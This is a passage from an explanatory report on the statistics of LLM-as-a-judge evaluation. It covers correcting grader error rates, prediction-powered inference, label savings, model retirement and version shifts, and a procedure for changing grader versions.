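For the tutor, this is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.60, or 66.7%. The 1,000 answers would then break down roughly as follows.

| | Good answers | Bad answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Grader fails | 67 | 233 | 300 |
| All | 667 | 333 | 1,000 |

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to language-model graders and points out that the raw score can be wrong in either direction. A grader with these error rates overstates any true pass rate below 75% and understates any above it. At 75%, wrongful passes and wrongful fails cancel out. The raw score also shrinks differences.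 If the tutor's true pass rate rose from 50% to 90%, the pass rate measured by the grader would rise only from 60% to 84%.

The correction can matter even more for rare behaviour. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking by AI models, applies the formula to the share of runs that its grader flags. If no model seeks power but the grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs, it will flag about 5% of all runs, and the formula corrects this to zero.

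### The margin of error

The corrected rate depends on three measured quantities, and each adds some uncertainty. With n graded answers, m₀ bad labelled answers and m₁ good ones, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where p is the observed pass rate, t the corrected one, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. For the tutor, this is (0.00021 + 0.00023 + 0.00040) / 0.36 = 0.0023. The standard error is 4.8 points, and the 95% interval is 66.7% plus or minus 9.5 points.

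Three quarters of that variance comes from the 200 labelled answers. Grading a million answers instead of a thousand would narrow the margin only to 8.2 points, while labelling 800 instead of 200 would narrow it to 6.3.

The uncorrected score, 70% plus or minus 2.8 points, looks far more precise, but its interval excludes the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with the same error rates. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected intervals almost never did, except where the two kinds of error canceled out.

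The correction may still be a poor use of the teacher's time. If she labelled 200 of the tutor's answers at random and ignored the grader, her estimate would have a margin of error of only 6.5 points. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both for the correction to beat human labels alone, even with unlimited graded answers. They tested seven graders on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

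### A second tutor with the same score

The school now tests another tutor, B, and the grader passes 70% of its answers too. But B tends to make the same mistakes as the grader, such as the fluent argument that equal changes cancel. On B's answers the grader's sensitivity is still 0.90, but its specificity is only 0.50. If half of B's answers are good, the grader passes 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 70% of them. The two tutors therefore get the same score even though their true shares of good answers differ by nearly 17 percentage points.

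Correcting both scores with the grader's error rates on the first tutor's answers doesn't help, because both scores become 66.7%. The grader misses more of B's mistakes than the first tutor's, which raises B's pass rate by 10 points, and dividing by 0.60 increases that error to 16.7 points. The school can detect the error only by labelling some of B's own answers.

The divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers at the same rate. The smaller it is, the more the formula magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

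Correcting two models' scores with one shared set of grader error rates can make a wrong comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw scores from the grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded its actual lead.

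This problem was visible in the labels, where J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the grader could barely tell Gemma's good answers from its bad ones. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference before sharing error rates between them. But a small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, and Gemma was actually 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

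High agreement with people doesn't rule out such reversals either. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if a grader agrees with the reference labels on a share r of answers, its score can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. If a grader agrees with people on 90% of each tutor's answers, its raw scores are guaranteed to rank the tutors correctly only when their true scores differ by more than 20 percentage points.

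Even with separate labels for each tutor, the sensitivity and specificity correction may be too imprecise to show whether the tutors differ. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled answers from B, its corrected rate is 50% plus or minus 16 points. The estimated gap between the tutors is then 16.7 plus or minus 18.6 points, so the school could not be confident that there was a gap.

### Subtracting the average error

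Prediction-powered inference uses the labels more directly. It measures how far the grader's pass rate on the labelled answers exceeds the true one, and subtracts the excess from the pass rate on all the answers:

corrected rate = pass rate on all answers − (pass rate on labelled answers − true rate on labelled answers)

This correction doesn't require separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, but it does require labelled answers that are representative of the answers being scored. The teacher's set of 100 good and 100 bad answers isn't representative. The grader passes 90 of the good answers and 30 of the bad ones, so it passes 60% of the set when only 50% are good. Subtracting that 10-point excess from the 70% pass rate on the answers being scored gives 60%, which is nearly 7 points too low.

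The set contains too many bad answers, so it exaggerates the effect of wrongful passes. A random sample of 200 of the tutor's answers would contain about 133 good ones and 67 bad ones. The grader would pass about 120 of the good answers and 20 of the bad ones, or 70% of the sample. The true rate is 66.7%, so the right correction is to subtract 3.3 points.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the grader:

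corrected rate = true rate on labelled answers + w × (pass rate on all answers − pass rate on labelled answers)

With w = 1, this is the formula above, and with w = 0, it uses only the teacher's labels. The best weight depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow those labels, and is about 0.53 for the first tutor. Because a poor grader gets a weight near zero, a low J does much less damage here than in the sensitivity and specificity correction.

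The same approach works for numerical scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example with synthetic data. A student shortens the feedback that an interview-practice program writes, and a grader scores 60 pieces of feedback from each version out of 25. The shorter version's true average is 1.5 points higher, but the grader favours long texts and gives the two versions almost the same average score. The student labels 15 pieces from each version. The grader's scores agree well with these labels (0.83, where 1 is perfect), so the student might easily have trusted the tie. The correction does not require knowing that length caused the error. It puts the shorter version 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

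### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods on the first tutor, with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labels. The margins come from the standard large-sample formulas.

| Method | What it assumes | Estimate with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | The grader makes no errors, or they cancel out | 70% ± 2.8 |
| Teacher's labels alone | She labelled a random sample of the answers | 66.7% ± 6.5 |
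| Sensitivity and specificity | The grader has the same two rates on labelled and new answers | 66.7% ± 9.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | The labelled answers are a random sample of those scored | 66.7% ± 6.3 |
| PPI++ | The same | 66.7% ± 5.4 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has lower variance in large samples than the sensitivity and specificity correction. This holds for any imperfect grader that does better than chance, provided the labelled items are a random sample. The best version of PPI++ has the lowest variance that any standard method can reach on pass-or-fail verdicts.

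They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people had chosen between Claude Opus 4 and one of three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as graders, and 10% of the votes, fewer than 50 per pair of models, served as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with plain prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96, almost the whole scale, with the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. That correction divides by J, which widens the intervals most when J is small, and the graders were weak at this task, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

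Lee and colleagues defend the older sensitivity and specificity correction for cases where the share of good answers differs between the labelled set and the work being scored. In their simulation, half of the new answers were good, while the share in the labelled set varied from 25% to 75%. The correction gave unbiased estimates across that range, whereas prediction-powered inference did so only when the two shares matched. Chen and colleagues leave such mismatches to future work.

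The disagreement is therefore mostly about where the labels come from. A school can make sure its labels are a random sample of the answers it is scoring, but it can't make sure a grader will err at the same rates on new work. For a single batch or a comparison between tutors, a fresh random sample with PPI++ is safer. The sensitivity and specificity correction is more useful when the school can't label each new batch and the batches differ mainly in how many answers are good. It fails if the kinds of bad answers change, for instance from slips in subtraction to fluent false arguments.

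Error rates can also vary within a batch. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the rates into the estimate and offers a version that treats different regions of the output separately. No method can fully correct for a very poor grader. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ put the right model ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8, which fell outside its interval.

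Arawjo recommends labelling at least 30 randomly chosen answers for each system or version being compared, and treats 15 as the minimum. Adjusting the grader's prompt after looking at the labelled answers makes the correction too small, because the grader will then do better on those answers than on the rest. Perfect agreement on a small sample is also a problem, because the method then corrects nothing. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding one invented error in each direction, which leaves the estimated bias at zero but widens the interval.

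Arawjo would apply the correction no matter how closely the grader appears to agree with human labels. In the simulations with pass-or-fail verdicts, a grader could reach a kappa of 0.81 with human labels, yet tests on its raw verdicts would still report a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Smaller random errors make these false positives more likely, because even a small bias can then produce a statistically significant difference.

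### Why individual verdicts stay wrong

Correcting the tutor's pass rate from 70% to 66.7% changes none of the 1,000 verdicts. The grader has still passed about 100 bad answers and failed about 67 good ones, and the formula doesn't identify any of them.

Changing verdicts to match the corrected total would make more of them wrong. Suppose the school turned 33 randomly chosen passes into fails. About 28 of those answers would be good, because six in seven of the passes are right. The total would be correct, but the number of wrong verdicts would rise from 167 to about 190. If these were pupils' answers, a teacher could re-mark all 300 fails and find the 67 pupils who deserved to pass, but the 100 wrongful passes would remain.

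Sunkavalli's essay audit measured how correcting a grader's average error affects its individual marks. For each grader, Sunkavalli calculated the average difference from the human scores on some labelled essays, then subtracted it from the grader's scores on 400 other essays. The table gives the typical error on those 400 essays, averaged over the twelve graders, on the 1,000-point scale. Sunkavalli added this test after the planned analysis, so it is exploratory.

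| Correction | Labelled essays | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Remove the average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Remove the average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Remove the average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Also match the spread of the scores | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of scores | 100 | 178 |

Correcting with ten labelled essays gave about three quarters of the improvement that a hundred gave. If removing the exact average difference between the grader's scores and the human marks would leave a typical error of s, estimating that difference from n essays leaves s × √(1 + 1/n). With s = 159, the formula matches the typical errors of 167, 162 and 160 points in the audit, so even unlimited labels would leave an error of about 159 points. The remaining error is disagreement about particular essays, partly due to errors in the human marks. Matching the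 whole distribution did worse than matching the average and spread because it fitted chance features of the 100 labelled essays.

Correcting the scores greatly reduced pass/fail errors but did not eliminate them. Amazon's Nova Lite marked the Brazilian essays 148 points below the human scores on average. Adding 148 points to every score has the same effect as lowering the pass mark from 600 to 452. With a correction based on 100 labelled essays, the share of essays wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%, but the share wrongly passed rose to 16%, so 26% were still on the wrong side of the pass mark. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve graders should make pass/fail decisions unassisted, even after correction.

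### How many labels a grader can save

Adding a grader's verdicts to a random sample of human labels makes an estimate more precise, as if the sample were larger. The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between verdicts and labels when a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Arawjo gives the formula

effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all answers))

For the first tutor, ρ² is 0.38, so the 200 labelled answers, combined with the 1,000 others, are worth about 293 labelled answers. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a grader when ρ² is below 0.2. A ρ² of 0.4 makes the labelled sample worth about one and a half times its size.

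The multiplier can't exceed 1 / (1 − ρ²), however many answers the grader marks. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, no other unbiased method does better using only the grader's verdicts and labels for a random sample of answers. They then consider a grader no better than the model it grades, meaning it agrees with the reference labels no more often than the model answers correctly. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so the multiplier is at most 2. A project that needs 1,000 human labels without a grader would still need at least 500 with this one.

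Suppose a strong model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the grader misjudges 10 of the answers, so the grader makes as many errors as the model. In the best case, the grader catches all 10 wrong answers but also fails 10 right ones. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the labels (ρ²) is then 0.44, and each label gives as much information as 1.8 labels would without the grader. If the grader's errors split evenly between wrongful passes and wrongful fails, that figure falls to about 1.25. Both graders agree with the labels 90% of the time, so the agreement rate doesn't show how much labeling a grader will save.

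Actual savings were often much smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible multiplier for leading models of 2024 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and for GPT-4 on human preferences between chatbot answers. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the multiplier exceeded two only when a leading model graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The figures would differ for current models, but the proof applies to any grader that meets its conditions.

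A better grader raises the limit. Dorner and colleagues put the maximum multiplier at four for a grader that makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades. A grader can have this advantage when judging an answer is much easier than producing one, or when there is enough data to train a specialised grader. Choosing which answers to label, instead of drawing them purely at random, may also help a little. A school that reuses the sensitivity and specificity it measured on earlier tutors avoids the limit because it labels nothing new. It then relies on the grader's version staying the same and on the next tutor not making the kind of mistakes that tutor B did.

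## Choosing, fixing and replacing a grader version

Error rates that a school measured last year apply only if this year's grader is the same model. Whether it is depends on the model name the school uses in its requests and how long the provider keeps that model available. Providers eventually retire even snapshots, which are names tied to one fixed version, so anyone who grades for more than a year or two will probably have to change graders.

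### Names and retirement rules

OpenAI's older snapshots have a date in their names, as in `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model and at least three for specialised variants, such as chat and coding models. Previews may get only two weeks. After the shutdown date, requests for the model through the standard API fail. The API also has an optional `shutdown_date` field, which a script can check daily.

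Anthropic's names are easier to misread. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, names have had no date since the Claude 4.6 generation, so `claude-opus-5` looks like an alias but is a snapshot. For older models, the undated name, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5`, was an alias. Anthropic doesn't change the weights or configuration behind a snapshot, but it sometimes changes the software around the model, including the safety classifiers and sampling code, which can slightly alter the replies.

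Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum notice period of 60 days, which is shorter than OpenAI's. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 got the minimum, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. Requests to a retired model return an error. Amazon Bedrock and the Claude service that Google manages set their own dates, so the same grader can be retired on different days depending on where a school buys it.

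On Google's Gemini API, requests for one model can be redirected to another. Google calls names such as `gemini-3.5-flash` stable, and its model guide says stable models "usually don't change". But on 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google deprecated it and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have also gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December. From 15 December, requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon, nine weeks after Argon's general release.

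Rerouting requests to another model keeps a chatbot working, but for a grader an error message would be safer. A school that asks for Gemini 2.5 Pro this month may get verdicts from a different model without any sign of the change. Someone who tried today to repeat Kohli's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the companies' own APIs would get an error for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers in place of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

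On Google Cloud, by contrast, requests to a retired model fail, according to Google's cloud documentation. In the Google forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user found that the cloud service listed a retirement date of 20 October 2026 for a model that had no shutdown date on the Gemini API.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a fixed version | Dated, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | Any full model name, such as `claude-opus-5` | "Stable" name, such as `gemini-3.8-flash` |
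| Name that can move | Alias, such as `chat-latest` | Short names of models before 4.6 | Names ending in `latest`; stable names after deprecation |
| Notice before retirement | Six months in general, three for special variants | 60 days | Two weeks for previews; Gemini 2.5 Pro got four |
| Requests after retirement | Refused | Refused | Sometimes refused, sometimes answered by a newer model |

### A fixed version is temporary

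On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of its general minimum of six. GPT-5 and o3, which shut down on 11 December, got the full six months. OpenAI allows exceptions for safety and compliance but gives no reason for the shorter notice. A school using an OpenAI grader should therefore plan for three months' notice.

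Google's assurances have not lasted as long. In September it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users but said they were "not deprecated" and would continue "until further notice". It deprecated two of them six weeks later.

Retirement dates are therefore worth checking before choosing a grader. Suppose a school wants to use one version from January to July 2027. Anthropic may retire Claude Opus 4.6 as early as 5 February, but it has promised to keep Opus 5.5 until at least 22 September. If the two did equally well on the school's labelled answers, Opus 5.5 would be the better choice. Preview models are a poor choice for grading that lasts longer than a few weeks.

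Many published benchmarks have the same problem because they name a particular closed model as the grader, and scores from another grader aren't directly comparable.

| Benchmark | Named grader | Closing date |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 |
| Arena-Hard, as Liu and colleagues ran it | GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | o3-mini | 23 October 2026 |
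| AlpacaEval 2 (general instructions) | GPT-4 Turbo preview, `gpt-4-1106-preview` | 26 March or 23 October 2026; OpenAI has listed both |
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | GPT-4 | 26 March or 23 October 2026, depending on the snapshot |

The old scores remain comparable with one another, but nobody can score a new model with the same grader. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1. Anyone who wants to continue a series of HealthBench scores has until 14 January to have both models grade the same answers. For benchmarks whose graders have already been withdrawn, a new grader can be compared with the old one only if someone kept the old answers and verdicts. The change probably matters least for Humanity's Last Exam, because its grader only checks whether a short answer matches a reference solution.

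### What to store with each verdict

A user who keeps only the final scores can't later tell a change of model from a change in the prompt or the software. The record for each verdict should include the following.

| Item | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Model name requested, and the name returned with the reply | The two can differ after an alias moves or a provider reroutes requests |
| Date, time and platform | Retirement dates differ between platforms, and repairs have dates |
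| Exact work graded, and full text of the prompt and rubric | A reworded rubric can change the scores |
| Settings and API version | The same model can accept different settings under different API versions |
| Raw reply | Someone can extract the verdict again if the software was faulty |
| Parser version, and whether parsing succeeded | A default score can pass for a verdict |

The parser, the program that extracts the score from the grader's reply, can affect the mark. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, each part of the Brazilian exam allowed only multiples of 40, but graders sometimes returned other numbers. Sunkavalli's software moved these to the nearest permitted mark and rounded ties down, so a 100 became an 80. The raw replies are still on file, so anyone who prefers another rule can apply it without calling the models again.

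An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows the problem with not keeping them. Two graders debated each pair of answers for up to three rounds. When Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest grader, debated a much stronger one, accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But when the software couldn't read a reply, it recorded a vote for answer A in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. The researchers saved the verdicts but not the replies or a record of which ones had failed to parse, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from the debate without running the experiment again.

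Users should also keep prompts in their own files. OpenAI used to let customers store reusable prompts on its platform, but scheduled that service to shut down on 30 November 2026. A provider can also remove a setting while keeping the model available. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 rejects the temperature setting, so a school that runs an older Claude model at temperature 0 also has to keep using an earlier API version.

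### How far scores move

The largest shifts so far come from conference reviewing. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review submissions to ICLR 2027, a large machine-learning conference, after the first human reviews but before the decisions. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as an accept. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the accept share fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Opus 5.5, released in September. On 60 papers, it fell by 53 points between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

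In six further comparisons of the same two pairs, the falls were 43 to 79 points and no paper moved up. Chance can't explain this, because running the same version twice moved at most five of about two dozen papers. On one sample of 24 papers, Opus 4.6 put 82% on the accept side and Opus 5.5 put 12%, while 31% of the human reviews were on that side. The older version was far more lenient than people, and the newer one was far stricter. A threshold that suited Opus 4.6 would have rejected nearly everything under Opus 5.5.

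A clearer prompt didn't help. Guo told both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers and that they should rate accordingly. Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%, and Opus 4.6 went up to 92%.

Much of the change came from what the versions wrote about the papers. Guo removed the scores from the written reviews and had each version rate the other's text. Replacing the older critiques with the newer ones lowered the accept share by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. In a neutral rewrite that kept the technical points, the Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these lists against 30 of the papers and found support for 83% of the weaknesses from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. So the newer version seems to have found more faults without inventing many more, but a paper with 27 small faults may still be good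 enough to accept.

The rankings changed less than the ratings. Each model estimated a paper's percentile among all submissions, and on 57 papers the percentiles from the two Opus versions had a rank correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 or 0.94 for two runs of the same version. If the underlying scores were normally distributed, about a third of the papers in the top 30% would change between versions, and roughly a sixth to a quarter would change between two runs of one version. Other product lines were less consistent. Percentiles from different versions of GPT Luna had a correlation of only 0.10 on 24 papers. Guo will test the models' scores against the conference's decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026. It isn't clear yet which version predicts them better.

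Sunkavalli's audit covered five version changes, using the same 977 Brazilian essays and the same prompt for each. The table also gives two measures of agreement with the human scores. Only the weighted kappa is affected by a grader's severity.

| Version change | Change in average score, out of 1,000 | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | .51 to .51 | .32 to .36 |
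| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | .51 to .53 | .36 to .25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | .55 to .56 | .36 to .35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | .47 to .50 | .18 to .33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | .50 to .53 | .38 to .38 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. No pair met the test for unchanged agreement, although Sunkavalli had expected some shifts to be silent, meaning that severity would change while agreement with people stayed the same. The correlations rose slightly or stayed level, so the newer versions ranked the essays at least as well. The averages moved in both directions. Nova 2 Lite went from 148 points below the human scores to 23 below, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 56 points below to 189 below.

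A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability would have reported a fall of 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores. Correcting each version's average against human marks on 100 essays removed this false decline almost exactly on average, but a single correction would have an error of up to 13 points in 95% of cases.

Newer versions don't necessarily grade better. Yang and colleagues compared four consecutive releases of MiniMax, through its API, on three sets of paired answers and one set of graded ones. They found no reliable gain between neighbouring releases, and the largest difference in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, though tests of this size could have missed small gains. Larger models didn't always grade better either. Going from the smallest Qwen3 model to one with 32 billion parameters raised accuracy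 from 46.3% to 67.8% on the adversarial LLMBar pairs, but lowered it from 59.5% to 53.0% on technical support questions. No grader led on all four sets, so a school can't rely on someone else's test to choose the best version for its own work.

### Three kinds of change

Scores can change in ways that need different remedies. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a grader version as a function that turns a piece of work into a score:

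score = g(w · z + b)

z is a list of the grader's assessments on separate criteria, such as evidence and style, and w is the weight it gives to each. The offset b raises or lowers all scores, and g converts the result to the marking scale. The formula is an idealisation, because nobody can observe z or w in a real grader, but a change to each part affects the scores differently.

Suppose essay A earns 8 for evidence and 4 for style, and essay B earns 5 for evidence and 8 for style. A grader that weights evidence at 0.7 and style at 0.3 scores A at 6.8 and B at 5.9.

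- **Moved origin.** If the new version takes one point off everything, A gets 5.8 and B gets 4.9. The order is the same, and adding a point back repairs both scores.
- **Changed order.** If the new version weights evidence at 0.4 and style at 0.6, A gets 5.6 and B gets 6.8. No conversion table from old scores to new ones can repair this in general, because two essays with the same old score can now deserve different new ones. Someone has to grade the old work again with the new version.
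- **Lost resolution.** If the new version gives 6 to nearly every essay, the scores no longer distinguish A from B. There is nothing left to recalibrate, and the version is unusable for this task.

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight models, which they could freeze exactly. The models scored 348 research proposals based on machine-learning submissions, and the researchers had human reviewers' scores and lists of defects for comparison. An anchor set held 48 of the proposals, including 12 sound and 12 flawed ones, and the other 300 formed the pool. Every column of the table except the last gives results for the pool.

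| Version change | Average shift, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Gap between sound and flawed anchors, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 1.88 to 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly none | 39% | 1.00 to 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 0.73 to 0.24 |

The difference between the two Qwen versions was mostly a shift of the whole scoring scale. The new version was more lenient with weak, middling and strong proposals alike, so recalibration could correct much of the average shift.

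The new version of Gemma ranked the proposals in a different order. Its average score shifted only slightly, but it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Every conversion the researchers tried did worse than leaving the old scores unchanged. Yet the new version was much better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones, so a changed order can be an improvement.

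The new version of Mistral gave the same score to 93% of the 300 proposals in the pool, so its scores could no longer separate most of them. A user who checked only the average would have seen a more lenient grader and lowered its scores to compensate. The software was working, since all 252 replies parsed. The model could still find flaws, but its scores no longer reflected them. Its explanations were specific to each proposal, and when it listed defects without scoring, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones.

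The collapse in the spread of scores depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread, though the scores still varied at least 42% less than the old version's. On 48 pieces of code review, the same new version easily separated good work from bad. A grader that passes a school's test in one subject can therefore still fail in another.

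Differences in what the versions knew about the proposals probably explain little of the gap between them. Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same sheet of facts about each proposal, and this narrowed the gap by at most 0.14 standard deviations. Irrelevant facts in the same format had about as much effect. Better background material in the prompt is therefore unlikely to make a new version mark like the old one.

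The three classes overlap in practice. Even for Qwen, the two versions' rankings of the pool were less alike than those from two runs of either version, and the 37% turnover was 12 points more than a second run would cause. Some proposals' scores moved further than others', and a linear conversion removed less than 8% of that variation. Guo's two Opus versions look similar to the Qwen pair, with a very large shift in the average and a smaller change in order. For such a pair, recalibration is enough for a user who reports averages, but a user who picks the top few should regrade everything with the new version.

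The studies also differ on whether a change of grader makes grading stricter or more lenient, so a user has to measure the direction of each change. In two of the three pairs Zhang and Yang tested, the newer grader was more lenient, contrary to the common belief that newer graders are harsher. They then tested two pairs through the providers' APIs and found that GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's larger "pro" model was more lenient than its "flash" model.

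### A changeover procedure

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls before the new version grades anything that matters. The steps below follow the order of their checks and add a comparison with human labels, because their test shows whether two versions are compatible but not which is more accurate.

1. **Label a set of real work.** It should contain weak, middling and strong pieces, with plenty near the pass mark. Zhang and Yang found 24 items barely enough for a healthy grader and used 48. In Sunkavalli's audit, 20 essays usually sufficed to detect four of the five shifts, and the 19-point shift needed about 100.
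2. **Score the set twice with the current version, and store everything.** The school can do this today, before it knows of any replacement. If the provider then closes or reroutes the model at short notice, the old half of the comparison is already on file.
3. **Score the same set twice with the new version.** The prompt and the parser should stay the same unless the new version rejects the old request.
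4. **Look at the spread.** If more than half the scores fall on one value, or sound and flawed work differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations, reject the version or try another prompt and start again.
5. **Compare the order.** If the two versions rank the work less alike than two runs of either version do, either keep the old version or rescore all the work that people will compare.
6. **Count the pieces that cross the pass mark.** If the order held but more than 10% of them cross it, recalibrate.
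7. **Check both versions against the labels.** The better grader is the one closer to the labels, whichever way its scores have moved.

Recalibration should match the new grader's scores to the human labels. Matching them to the old grader's scores would carry over its errors, including any excessive harshness that the new version had corrected.

The last step can reverse a first impression. Suppose a school has 200 labelled answers to the coat question, and the new version passes 124 of them where the old one passed 140. The new version fails 20 answers that the old one passed, and passes 4 that the old one failed. According to the labels, 17 of the 20 newly failed answers were wrong and 3 of the 4 newly passed answers were right, so the new version corrects 20 mistakes and makes 4 new ones. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur about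 once in 650 trials. The lower pass rate reflects an improvement, which the school would lose by recalibrating the new version to the old rate.

Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing most of their data and describe them as a proposal. They then applied the thresholds unchanged to the two API pairs, and both pairs met the criteria for recalibration. They also checked GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the larger pool. The two versions gave different pass/fail results for 12.5% of the anchor set but 33% of the pool, and recalibration reduced the pool figure to 19%. The test had identified the right kind of change but badly underestimated its size. A school whose result is close to a threshold should score a few hundred more pieces before deciding.

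### Whether to move before the deadline

Staying on the old version keeps this term's marks comparable with last term's and requires no changes until the provider closes the model. But the school also keeps the old version's mistakes, and some replacements are much better. A school that stayed on Gemma 3 for consistency would have kept a grader that separated sound from flawed work about a quarter as well as its successor did. A school that waited to switch between MiniMax releases would have lost little.

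The labelled set is a better basis than the release notes for deciding whether to switch to a new version. If the new version makes clearly fewer errors on the set, the school should switch at the next break, such as the end of a term, so that no class has marks from two graders. If the two versions do about equally well, the school can keep the old one until the provider announces a closing date, then switch at the last break before that date. The only good reasons to switch in the middle of a batch are a serious error in the old version or a closing date that falls before the batch ends.

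Rescoring old work is often cheap. Sunkavalli's calls cost about 0.4 cents each, so regrading 5,000 essays at that price would cost about $20. Changing marks that pupils have already received is harder. A school that can't reopen those marks can leave them as they are and still rescore the old essays for its own statistics, so that it compares year groups using the same grader.

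## Detecting unannounced changes in the grader

In the forum post *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, a developer who had used Gemini to score short audio clips with the same settings since April reported that the scores had become less consistent, and asked whether Google had switched to a different model under the same name. But the developer was comparing new clips with earlier ones of the same kind, so the clips could have caused the difference. Scoring the April clips again would have been a better test.

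### What can change behind a fixed name

A request to a named model goes through a system that includes more than the model's weights. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list hidden instructions, safety filters, default settings, serving software and hardware among the parts that providers update without changing the name. Providers can also point an alias to a new model and record the change only in a line of a changelog.

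Hidden instructions and defaults can greatly affect a model's output. The version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered hidden instructions three times in 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about its programming tool to three changes, including a lower default for how much the model reasons and a new instruction to write less. It also states that "The API was not impacted", so it is not evidence that any grader called through the API had changed.

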